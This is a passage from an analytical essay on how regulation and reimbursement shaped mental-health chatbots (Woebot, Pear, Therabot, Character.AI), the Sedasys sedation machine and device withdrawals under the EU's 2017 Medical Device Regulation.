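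This is the founder's account, and the company has not published figures that would let an outsider check it. The app had run for eight years without authorization, and Aguilar mentions no FDA order to close it, which complicates the account. The company needed authorization to say that its software treated depression and to ask insurers to pay for it as a treatment. In the break-even condition, this meant paying F, the cost of proof, to get a higher margin per user, m. Whether F was worth paying depended on how much insurers would pay afterward, which another company had already learned.

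### Authorized and bankrupt

Unlike Woebot Health, Pear Therapeutics won FDA authorization in 2017 for reSET, a prescription app for people with drug or alcohol problems. The authorization followed a trial of about 400 patients, in which 40.3 percent of those who used the app alongside counseling stayed abstinent, compared with 17.6 percent of those who had standard treatment. The FDA later cleared two more Pear products, for opioid addiction and insomnia. The company went public in 2021 at a value of about $1.6 billion.

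Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. Its 2022 revenue was less than $13 million, and an auction of its products and patents raised about $6 million. The chief executive, Corey McCann, wrote that insurers could refuse to pay even for treatments that were effective and saved money. His account is as self-interested as Darcy's, and insurers may have doubted that the apps were worth their price, which the FDA does not assess. But the difficulty of getting authorized doesn't explain Pear's failure, because the company had three authorizations.

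Pear collapsed two years before Woebot closed, and any investor considering WB001 would have known about it. Even if the FDA had waived every requirement, Woebot Health would still have had to persuade the same insurers, with weaker evidence than Pear's. A company that has raised $90 million can usually afford a trial, but it also needs a reason to expect revenue afterward.

Other companies have obtained FDA clearance for similar software. In March 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app that combines brain-training exercises with CBT lessons, for adults who take antidepressants. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, an app for symptoms of schizophrenia such as loss of motivation, according to Moen (2026) in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, which was written for the maker of another mental health app. Neither app is a chatbot. Drug companies helped develop both, and they can wait longer for sales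 than a startup can. Structured software can therefore get clearance, but Darcy could still be right that the process is too expensive for a small company.

The other part of the background is ChatGPT, which from late 2022 let anyone talk at length, for free, with a chatbot that understood unexpected replies. Woebot's script must have looked dated beside it. The company could keep its old software or rebuild it around a language model, but under FDA rules a rebuilt version would have been a new product that nobody knew how to test. This half of Darcy's explanation is the sounder one, and the FDA's later actions support it.

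### Therabot and the cost of supervision

Therabot, a generative chatbot, has since done better in a trial than Woebot did. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College built it by training a language model further on therapy conversations their team had written. They tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of the participants Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

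After four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. At eight weeks they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The effect sizes were about 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating concerns. These are roughly twice Woebot's, but the two trials are not directly comparable because Woebot's control group received a book, and it is easier to outperform a waiting list.

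Staff monitored Therabot's conversations with patients and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. That is about one intervention for every four users. The trial therefore showed that Therabot works when staff supervise it, but did not test whether it works unsupervised.

The cost of supervision grows with the number of users, unlike that of a trial or an audit. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour and can read a conversation in a third of the time it took, reviewing one patient's conversations costs about $80, twice the yearly margin per user of the hypothetical software in the first section. A maker could cut this cost sharply by having software pick out the worrying messages for a person to read, but the maker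 would then have to prove that the software catches them.

Joe Braidwood, who founded the therapy app Yara AI, decided that he could not solve this problem. Yara was also generative and had users in the low thousands. Braidwood closed it in November 2025 and cancelled a planned subscription service. He said that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous when someone in crisis or with deep trauma turned to it. Yara had run out of money that summer, so a lack of funds could also explain this closure. But he told *Fortune* that safety concerns had made him reluctant to approach an interested investor. His account is more believable than most because he blamed his own product rather than the rules.

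### One use, two sets of rules

No regulator had to approve ChatGPT before people began confiding in it. The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, which it judges mainly by the maker's claims. A chatbot advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore a medical device, while a general assistant is not, even if many customers talk to it about their depression.

Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a survey in which 24 percent of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. As of November 2026 the FDA had authorized no chatbot for mental health care, so all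 of those young people were using unauthorized products, and few of them can have been using one that clinicians had designed for the purpose.

There is a case for treating apps that claim to treat depression differently from general assistants. Someone who reads such a claim may stop seeing a therapist, whereas few people would give up treatment because a general assistant can also discuss sadness. A claim also gives the regulator something definite to test. But a bad reply to a suicidal user does the same harm whether or not the company makes a medical claim. The rule also discourages companies from gathering evidence, because a company that runs a trial and advertises the result becomes a device maker, while one that never studies the question stays outside the FDA's reach.

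State laws at first widened the gap. In 2025 Illinois and Nevada banned AI products that claim to provide mental health treatment, and Utah set limits that include protection for users' health information, according to MarketBeat's *Regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, a reprint of an Associated Press story. Some apps blocked users in states with bans. Many of the laws did not cover general chatbots, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), a fuller version of the same story. The bans did not cause Woebot's closure, which the company announced before either state had acted, but they make a successor harder to launch.

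In the Star's version, Vaile Wright, who oversees health care innovation at the American Psychological Association, argues that science-based chatbots with expert input and human monitoring could change mental health care, because providers are scarce and treatment is expensive. Woebot came closer to that description than most products, but Illinois and Nevada ban any such product that openly claims to provide treatment.

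Legislators have since turned to general chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026, of which 16 became law. Some of the new laws stop general chatbots such as ChatGPT from giving mental health advice to young users, News From The States reports. The gap between the rules for general chatbots and those for declared treatments is narrowing, largely because of the new limits on general chatbots, while the makers of declared treatments have had little relief.

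### Character.AI and the cost of being sued

Companies that offer general chatbots also face lawsuits over harm after it allegedly happens. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on his treatment. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, faced several suits from families who said that its bots had driven teenagers to suicide or self-harm. Some of its characters posed as therapists. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) reports that several of the five tested encouraged negative attitudes toward medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice.

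Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". If the legal burden was the cause, general chatbots also bear tuning costs, and the complaint that they have an unfair advantage over Woebot is much weaker.

The company's accounts suggest a different order. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) sets out the figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration:

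| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total |
| Highest monthly revenue ever, all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million a month |

Character.AI spent about $7 million a month on computing in 2026, more than it had ever earned in a month. The company admits in its filings that it would have been losing money even without lawsuits or regulators, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Legal pressure probably reduced revenue as well, since Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, but it was already losing money before then.

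The bankruptcy therefore shows that companies behind general chatbots face legal costs, but not that those costs can shut a chatbot down. It also shows a weakness in relying on liability instead of requiring proof before sale. Families can collect damages only from a company that has money, and Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the court would treat their lawsuits. OpenAI, Google and Meta can pay damages, and they can absorb legal costs that would put a small company out of business, so relying on lawsuits favors large general chatbots over small specialist ones almost as much as requiring approval does.

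The Character.ai platform may survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform and plans to keep it running. The buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), which also reports resistance from state regulators. A bankruptcy judge will consider the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

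### The FDA's search for a test

In November 2025, four months after Woebot closed, the FDA took up the question Darcy had complained about. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a language model, for adults with major depression. The panel made recommendations on what evidence a maker should need before selling such a chatbot, how to monitor it afterward, how to label it, and how it should fit into a patient's care (Orrick, *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025).

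The FDA followed in August 2026 with a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. Its central idea is competency assessment, in which a chatbot's maker would first test it on benchmarks outside the clinic and then confirm the results with patients, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. A tester can compare each output of a locked program such as IDx-DR with the right answer, but a chatbot has no fixed set of outputs to check. Licensing boards similarly assess doctors without being able to check everything they will say. The paper also proposes grading risk on two axes and matching the amount of monitoring after sale to the grade.

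Another proposal, from the FDA, would particularly help startups, most of which build on a larger company's model and may know little about how it was made. The model's developer could file information about it with the agency in confidence, and FDA reviewers could consult the file when they assess a startup's product. The file would not authorize the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The startup would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective, so it would still need a clinical trial, usually the largest part of F.

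Comments closed on October 19. MedTech Dive reports that device companies are waiting to see what the FDA will do, and that their main questions are how to evaluate such products and how to make sure they keep working over time. A government spokesperson told the site that the responses would inform future guidance. Seventeen months after Woebot closed, a company in its position would still not know what evidence the FDA wants.

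### Selling before proof

The FDA is trying a different approach in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies sell digital devices before authorization while they collect data on how patients fare. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for measurable improvements in patients' health instead of for each service. On July 22, the FDA (2026) picked the first participant, Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, with a program for people who have or may develop type 2 diabetes. The agency plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

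TEMPO makes the break-even condition easier to meet by letting a maker earn money while it gathers evidence and giving it more years on sale. It also supplies a payer, which Pear lacked. Woebot Health needed both the earlier sales and the payer.

One criticism is that patients use these products before anyone has shown that they work, and that data from ordinary use may never show it. Depression often improves without treatment. On the Therabot waiting list, depression scores fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half the fall among people who used the chatbot. Data from ordinary use include no waiting list for comparison, so a useless app for depression would appear to help, and a program that pays for improvement might pay for that app.

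Rare harms are even harder to detect. When no patient in a group suffers a particular harm, the highest plausible rate of that harm is about three divided by the number of patients. If 3,000 people used a chatbot in the pilot and it contributed to no suicides, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 deaths among a million users.

Officials reply that the pilot will give them the evidence. Abe Sutton, who runs the Medicare innovation center behind ACCESS, said that it would help produce the "real-world evidence needed to evaluate promising new technologies responsibly". The FDA continues to evaluate each device during the pilot, and makers must monitor and report results. This reply is persuasive for a glucose program, where a blood test shows whether patients improved, but weaker for a chatbot unless the FDA also requires a comparison group. Even so, many patients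 would realistically use a general chatbot that collects no clinical data instead, and a monitored product would be safer.

A second criticism is that about 40 companies can sell early while their competitors must first pay for proof. Selling early would most help small firms that cannot afford to wait, but the first company the FDA chose has billions of dollars in annual sales.

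## Sedasys, a sedation machine approved and then withdrawn

The Sedasys machine gave patients the sedative propofol during bowel and stomach examinations, so that a doctor and a nurse could work without an anesthesiologist. Its maker, Ethicon Endo-Surgery, was part of Johnson & Johnson and could afford the kind of large trial that Woebot Health never ran. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 through premarket approval, its route for high-risk devices. In March 2016 Ethicon announced that it would stop selling the machine.

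### Who may give propofol

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, often to look for cancer or growths that could become cancer. In an upper endoscopy, the camera goes down the throat to the stomach. Most patients want sedation for either procedure. Traditionally, a nurse injects midazolam, a sedative, and fentanyl, a painkiller, on the doctor's instructions. The patient becomes drowsy but still responds to voice or touch, a state called moderate sedation.

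Propofol takes effect within a minute and wears off in four to eight minutes, so patients recover faster. But unlike midazolam and fentanyl, it has no antidote, and a little too much can make a drowsy patient unconscious and stop their breathing. Its American label therefore restricts its use to people trained in general anesthesia. In practice, an anesthesiologist or nurse anesthetist gives the drug and bills separately. Lin reports in *Sedation for routine gastrointestinal endoscopic procedures* that propofol use among Medicare patients having endoscopies rose from 14 percent in 2003 to 48 percent in 2013. He cites an estimate that using anesthesiologists for low-risk patients adds $3.2 billion to American health spending over ten years.

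Ethicon wanted to give gastroenterologists a legal way to use propofol themselves. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential US market at 15 million procedures.

### How the machine controlled the dose

The doctor chose a starting rate, up to 75 micrograms of propofol per kilogram per minute. At a rate of 50, an 80-kilogram patient would receive a larger first dose over three minutes, then 4 milligrams a minute. Every three to five minutes, a recorded voice and a vibrating handset prompted the patient to squeeze. A slow squeeze suggested that the sedation was getting too deep, and the machine then limited any increase in the rate.

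Sedasys also tracked breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. If oxygen fell to 92 percent, the machine sounded an alarm, paused the drug, and restarted it at a lower rate once the level recovered. If oxygen fell much further or the patient stopped breathing, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it. Meanwhile, it increased the patient's oxygen flow from 2 liters a minute to as much as 12.

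The machine could lower the dose but never raise it. A nurse could press a button to give a small extra dose. In the trial, the button worked even when the patient had stopped breathing or responding, although the machine displayed a warning. Staff used the button in 77 percent of the colonoscopies.

### The 2007 trial

Ethicon tested the machine on 1,000 adults at eight American centers between March and October 2007, randomly assigning 496 to Sedasys and 504 to the traditional drugs. In both groups, a nurse without anesthesia training gave the sedation. The main measure was how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90 percent, multiplied by how long it stayed there, so 20 seconds at 85 percent would count as 100. The results below come from the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013).

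| Average result | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, traditional drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, traditional drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen shortfall | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctor's satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |
| Patient's satisfaction, out of 100 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.9 |

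The colonoscopy result is strong. Two centers had far more low-oxygen episodes than the rest, but the difference between sedation methods remained when the FDA excluded them. In upper endoscopy, the difference in oxygen shortfall could easily have been due to chance. Patients sedated with Sedasys recovered faster in both procedures but were only slightly more satisfied. The difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant when the FDA analyzed the two procedures separately, but it was in the published paper, which combined them. Everyone knew which method they were using, so the doctors' scores may partly reflect enthusiasm for a new machine.

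The trial also nearly ended the project, because twelve patients on Sedasys became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five on the traditional drugs. Some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder. If the machine made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in seven. Egan, an anesthesiologist who advised the maker, notes in *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* that none of the deep episodes on Sedasys led to breathing or heart complications.

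Sedasys was effective in the sense that a trial showed it did its stated job. But the trial compared it only with midazolam and fentanyl, so the results could not show whether Sedasys was as safe as an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the more expensive service it was supposed to replace.

### Five years from application to approval

Ethicon applied for FDA approval in March 2008. In May 2009 a panel of outside experts voted 8 to 2 to approve the machine with conditions, but the FDA rejected it in 2010 because of the episodes of deep sedation and because the company's plan for training staff to handle them had not been tested in a clinical study.

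The American Society of Anesthesiologists had opposed the machine before the panel and welcomed the rejection. The society objected that there was too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*.

The FDA also asked for data from a control group treated by anesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson replied that the agency had never raised the idea before, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*. The complaint has some merit, because the company had met FDA staff six times between 2002 and 2004 to discuss its plans. Meeting a request for a different control group after the trial means paying for a second trial.

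Ethicon appealed and was granted a December 2011 hearing before a rarely used disputes panel. It dropped the appeal days before the hearing, when the FDA agreed to review its decision quickly (FDAnews' *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to "Expeditious" Review* (2011)). The FDA approved the machine on May 3, 2013. Ethicon then redesigned some of the hardware and software, which needed another FDA approval. The first hospital to use the machine routinely started in September 2014. Canada and the European Union had both approved it in May 2010.

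### What the conditions required

Each condition the FDA attached to its approval made the machine more expensive to use or reduced the number of eligible patients.

| Condition | Harm it addressed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only healthy adults or those with mild illness | Sicker patients cope worse with lost oxygen | Fewer eligible patients |
| Only colonoscopy and upper endoscopy | Nobody had tested other procedures | No sales to other departments |
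| One person who does nothing but manage the sedation | Staff may miss a patient slipping too deep | Less flexible use of nurses |
| Training in propofol and in keeping airways open | Staff may not know how to rescue a patient | Course fees and time off work |
| An anesthesia professional on site | Staff may fail to rescue a patient | Pay for someone on standby |
| Two follow-up studies by the maker | Training may not work in ordinary clinics | Research on about 8,300 patients |

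The patient limit, which excluded people with severe illness, was tighter than it looks. Carl Noback, who directs an anesthesia services company, said in *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article from the operating-room nurses' association AORN, that most colonoscopy patients have either mild or severe illness and few are fully healthy.

The standby condition was also vague. The FDA defined it as having a professional on site who could respond to an emergency. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who led the anesthesiologists' committee on Sedasys, told AORN that the wording left it unclear whether the professional had to be in the room, a few minutes away or somewhere in the building.

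The FDA offered a way to remove that condition through the follow-up studies. The larger study would enroll 7,430 patients and aim to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 needed rescue by an anesthesia professional. The condition would stay if there were two rescues, or one caused by poor training. Even if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, about 44 percent of such studies would see two or more rescues, so a very safe machine could easily have failed. The condition would also stay if staff failed to respond to a single alarm in the smaller study, which would enroll 866 patients.

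### Two hospitals' experience

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used Sedasys more than any other American hospital. Its doctors compared 2,677 colonoscopies done with the machine to 2,286 done the year before with the traditional drugs in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017). Average time in the recovery room fell from 45.6 minutes to 31, and the share of patients who arrived there awake rose from 49 to 83 percent. Two patients briefly needed a mask to help them breathe. In one case the doctor called an anesthesiologist, who found that the patient had already recovered.

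Five of these doctors had worked as consultants for Sedasys, and they had no record of complications among the earlier patients for comparison. Their results still match the trial closely. In upper endoscopy, six of 926 patients needed a mask, according to Lin's review, almost nine times the rate for colonoscopy.

Loma Linda University Medical Center in California began by using Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy, but found that disposable parts raised the cost of each case and that setup took longer. It eventually reserved the machine for patients who were hard to sedate with the traditional drugs. Michael Volk, the center's head of gastroenterology, told AORN that Sedasys improved safety and satisfaction for those patients but did not necessarily make the unit more efficient.

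### Who would have kept the savings

AORN puts the cost of Sedasys at $150 to $200 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesia provider. The machine cost up to $200,000. Virginia Mason performed about 4,000 procedures a year on seven machines, or roughly 570 each. Assuming a machine lasts five years, a $200,000 purchase price adds about $70 to each procedure. With a per-procedure cost of $175, the midpoint of AORN's range, the total is $245, which is $355 less than AORN's lowest figure for an anesthesia provider.

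The standby condition reduces this saving, especially for small clinics. If an anesthesia professional on standby costs $2,000 a day, a clinic performing 20 procedures a day would pay an extra $100 for each and still save $255. A clinic performing five a day would pay an extra $400 for each, which is more than it would save. The break-even point would be about six procedures a day. A hospital that already has anesthesiologists in the building for surgery might pay almost nothing extra.

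So the machine could have saved the health system money even with someone on standby, but the clinic would not have received the savings. Insurers typically pay a clinic one fee for a colonoscopy, including equipment, supplies and drugs, while an anesthesia provider bills the insurer separately. A clinic therefore pays nothing to bring in an anesthesia provider. If it uses Sedasys instead, the insurer saves at least $600 and the clinic loses $245.

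Clinics that used midazolam and fentanyl had a different reason to switch, since faster recovery reduces staff time. Virginia Mason saved more than $14,000 a month in recovery-room overtime, or roughly $42 for each of its approximately 330 monthly procedures. That is far below the cost of using the machine, although a clinic could gain more by fitting in extra patients. Insurers would not pay for Pear's apps, but they were already paying generously for the service Sedasys would have replaced, and clinics had no reason to end those payments.

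### Why Ethicon withdrew it

Ethicon said it was leaving the business to focus on faster-growing products, and denied that safety was a reason. Johnson & Johnson was cutting jobs in its medical device division at the time. Andrew Ross, who ran the gastroenterology section at Virginia Mason, told AORN that the company had described the decision as purely economic. The restructuring probably explains the timing, but it doesn't explain why Sedasys was among the products dropped, because a company looking for growth would have kept a machine that was selling well.

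A company insider told the *Wall Street Journal* that interest in Sedasys had never met expectations, according to AORN. *MIT Technology Review* also attributed the withdrawal to poor sales. Payment rules are the best explanation for the poor sales, because the rules applied to every clinic and would have remained even if the FDA had dropped all its conditions.

The FDA's conditions reduced the market further, mainly by excluding sicker patients and making small clinics pay for standby cover. Virginia Mason still used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures, with specially trained nurses and an anesthesia professional in the building, so the conditions did not make it unworkable. In 1.4 percent of the colonoscopies it studied, the hospital went beyond the FDA's patient limit by using the machine on people whose severe illness did not affect the heart or lungs. The terminated follow-up studies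 also mattered, because a company that expected the standby condition to be lifted could have forecast sales to many more clinics.

Anesthesiologists opposed the machine, which threatened a large and growing source of their income. They also had a safety argument, which the trial's deep-sedation figures supported. The FDA later rejected the machine, delaying the American launch by about three years, but the agency gave its own reasons, and the influence of the anesthesiologists' society is hard to measure. The standby condition then gave the profession more influence over sales, because a clinic could use the machine only if an anesthesia professional agreed to wait nearby, without a fee for each patient, while a nurse did work that the professional could have billed for.

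The arrangement could work when anesthesiologists cooperated. Virginia Mason's study of the machine had two co-authors from its anesthesiology department. Apfelbaum, whose society had fought the approval, told AORN he was disappointed by the withdrawal. Opposition probably delayed Sedasys and narrowed its market, but even clinics that faced no local resistance had no financial reason to buy it.

One explanation for the withdrawal of Sedasys is that its sedation was too light. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) gives three reasons why doctors did not take to the machine: it could only reduce the dose, its dosing schedule was too slow for short upper endoscopies, and the FDA had limited it to moderate sedation. Doctors in the trial were much more satisfied with Sedasys than with the traditional drugs, but the trial did not compare it with the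 deep sedation that some doctors were used to having an anesthesiologist provide. This explanation is plausible for upper endoscopy but less so for colonoscopy, because the staff at Virginia Mason were delighted with the machine for that procedure.

The rough test of removing every tuning cost gives an odd result here, because regulation also created the demand for Sedasys. The label on propofol gave Ethicon a market, which the conditions on the device then reduced. Nurses in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland routinely give propofol without such a machine. If American rules had allowed the same, clinics would have had little reason to pay $200,000 for one.

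### Sedation without the machine

Later results at Virginia Mason suggest that the machine itself contributed little beyond its dosing and safety protocol. Towards the end of 2016 the hospital kept that protocol but had nurses deliver the propofol with ordinary hospital pumps. *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2021) compared 3,331 of these patients with 3,603 sedated by the machine. Average recovery time was 24.8 minutes with the pumps and 31.7 with Sedasys. Four patients in the pump group needed breathing support through a mask, compared with eight in the Sedasys group.

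The comparison is between patients from different years, and the nurses had already learned the protocol on the machine. A difference of four patients could also be due to chance. Still, trained nurses with a good protocol seem to have done about as well without the automatic safeguards, at least in one experienced hospital with low-risk patients, so these patients probably lost little when Ethicon withdrew the machine.

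Other hospitals could not copy the method so easily. It departs from propofol's label, and Lin reports that Indiana University and other American institutions had given up an earlier form of nurse-administered propofol because of regulatory and legal obstacles. Sedasys gave a hospital legal cover as well as a pump, and that cover probably mattered more to a cautious hospital than to Virginia Mason.

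It is unclear whether any comparable system has been authorized since. The FDA places such systems in its highest risk class, so a competitor would need its own premarket approval. The FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists the original approval under another company, Scott Laboratories, and shows both follow-up studies as terminated. Anyone who revived Sedasys would therefore still be bound by the standby condition and would have to complete new studies to remove it.

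## Medical devices withdrawn under the European Union's 2017 rules

Money already spent proving that a device is safe and works gives a company no reason to withdraw it, but having to pay for that proof again can. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, requires new proof even for devices already in use. The expense is modest for a widely used product, but it may determine whether anyone keeps making a catheter that about a thousand newborns need each year.

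### Breast implants, metal hips and the old directives

Before the 1990s, each European country set its own standards for medical devices. Three EU directives then introduced shared requirements. The maker of a medium- or high-risk device had to apply to a notified body, an organization designated by an EU state to check products. The notified body charged the maker for this work. With a certificate from any notified body, the maker could put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

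The directives were mainly meant to help trade, according to *Orphan Medical Devices and Pediatric Cardiology* (Melvin, Kenny and colleagues, 2022). A company could get a high-risk device certified without a clinical study by relying on laboratory tests or claiming it was equivalent to an existing device. Europeans got some complex devices several years before Americans did, but safety alerts and recalls were more common for devices that Europe approved first.

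Two scandals discredited this system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved, harming thousands of women worldwide. Some metal-on-metal artificial hips shed particles that damaged surrounding tissue, and many patients needed a second operation. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) attributes the failures of this period partly to thin clinical data and weak oversight of notified bodies.

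The two cases call for different remedies. PIP committed fraud, so a clinical study of the approved implant would not have exposed it, but an unannounced inspection that tested the silicone might have. Notified bodies varied widely in how they used such inspections. The hip makers sold the product they had described, so better studies before and after sale could have revealed the problem earlier.

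### What the regulation changed

The MDR took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. It requires makers to provide stronger clinical evidence, especially for implants and other high-risk devices, and to keep collecting data after sale. It also moves many products into higher risk classes. Under the directives, makers could certify most medical software themselves, but the MDR requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

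The EU's 2017 rules set a deadline, originally May 2024, by which every older device that needed a notified body had to have a new certificate. Makers must renew these certificates every five years. The United States, by contrast, let existing devices stay on sale when it began regulating devices in 1976.

The notified bodies also had to qualify again, which took almost three years on average. There had once been 96, but by July 2022 only 31 had qualified under the MDR. According to Melvin and colleagues, notified bodies had by then reported issuing 1,069 new certificates out of at least 24,073 that makers needed to renew. By October 2025 there were 51 notified bodies, and companies no longer regarded capacity as a main problem.

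Applicants also had trouble finding out what evidence they needed. An American company can ask the FDA about this before it starts a study. Melvin and colleagues report that a European company could not get such advice from its notified body, so it had to submit its application and wait for objections.

### What certification costs and how long it takes

A manufacturer normally needs one certificate for its quality system, which covers how it designs and makes its products, and another for any higher-risk device. The Commission's evaluation gives average costs from a survey of manufacturers and average fees from a survey of notified bodies. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded, gives later figures from manufacturers.

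| Cost of one certificate | Quality system | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 evaluation, average total | €882,988 | €385,617 |
| 2025 evaluation, average fee | €48,968 | €68,309 |
| 2026 survey, average total | €88,867 | €194,785 |
| 2026 survey, median total | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| 2026 survey, median fee | €32,500 | €50,000 |

The totals include staff time and paperwork as well as the notified body's fee. The average total for a quality-system certificate is ten times higher in the evaluation than in the later survey, but costs almost certainly did not fall that far. The later survey excluded answers above €1 million, and a few very large answers can greatly raise an average based on 56 companies. The medians are a better guide to what a typical company pays. Maintaining either certificate adds a median of €30,000 a year.

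Companies had reasons to give high figures. The Austrian institute ran its survey from January to March 2026, just after the Commission had proposed a reform that would cut companies' costs. It distributed the link through trade associations, public authorities and social media, so it could not calculate a response rate. It received 213 usable replies, down from 658 in the first round two years earlier. Of the 213, 152 came from makers of medical devices other than laboratory tests. Europe has about 34,000 device manufacturers, and those with a grievance are more likely than others to fill in a long questionnaire about certification.

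All 51 notified bodies answered a parallel survey, but they have a reason to report short times. Of those that gave a time for certifying both a quality system and a product, 53 percent said 13 to 18 months. Among manufacturers, 54 percent said more than 18 months. The Commission's evaluation attributes about half the time to notified bodies and half to manufacturers. More than 70 percent of notified bodies said that over half the clinical reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Manufacturers would reply that they had not been told what a complete report should contain.

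### Planned and recorded withdrawals

In a 2022 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe, more than half the companies planned to reduce their range, and those companies expected to drop 33 percent of their devices, according to Critical Catalyst's *Availability of Medical Devices in Europe After MDR Implementation*. If they had about as many devices on average as the others, the cuts would amount to roughly a sixth of all the respondents' devices.

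These were plans, and the companies announced them while their industry was seeking more time. Two large national trade associations had warned of a "disaster for patients" unless the EU postponed its deadline. The German association BVMed (2025) and three others said they ran a later survey to gather evidence "in support of a revision proposal". The answers may still be true, but a company that expects its answer to influence the law has little reason to be cautious.

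In the Austrian institute's survey, which asked what companies had already done, 73 of the 152 manufacturers had stopped supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for stopping | Companies, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval | 46 |
| Low sales | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| Replacement by a newer product | 16 |
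| End of the product's life | 14 |
| Recall or safety concern | 1 |

Reapproval was clearly a major reason, but each company counts once, whether it dropped one product or fifty. Manufacturers also discontinue devices in ordinary years, and nobody has comparable figures from before 2021. Only five of the 73 said they had dropped a device for a rare condition or other small patient group.

Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities before they interrupt or stop the supply of a device if this could seriously harm patients. The Commission had received about 40 notices when it published its evaluation in December, and about a third concerned devices with no alternative. The requirement does not cover earlier withdrawals, and some companies may not have reported. The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate how far the new rules had reduced supply, and it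 had no reliable count of the devices that had been on sale.

### A balloon catheter for newborn heart defects

In fewer than one birth in 3,000, the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped, a defect called transposition of the great arteries. Blood from the lungs goes back to the lungs, and blood from the body goes back to the body without picking up oxygen. The baby survives only if enough blood mixes through an opening between the heart's upper chambers. In 1966 the American doctor William Rashkind developed a way to enlarge this opening. A doctor threads a catheter through a vein and across the opening, inflates a balloon at its tip and pulls the balloon back sharply. The wider opening keeps the baby alive until surgeons can correct the defect.

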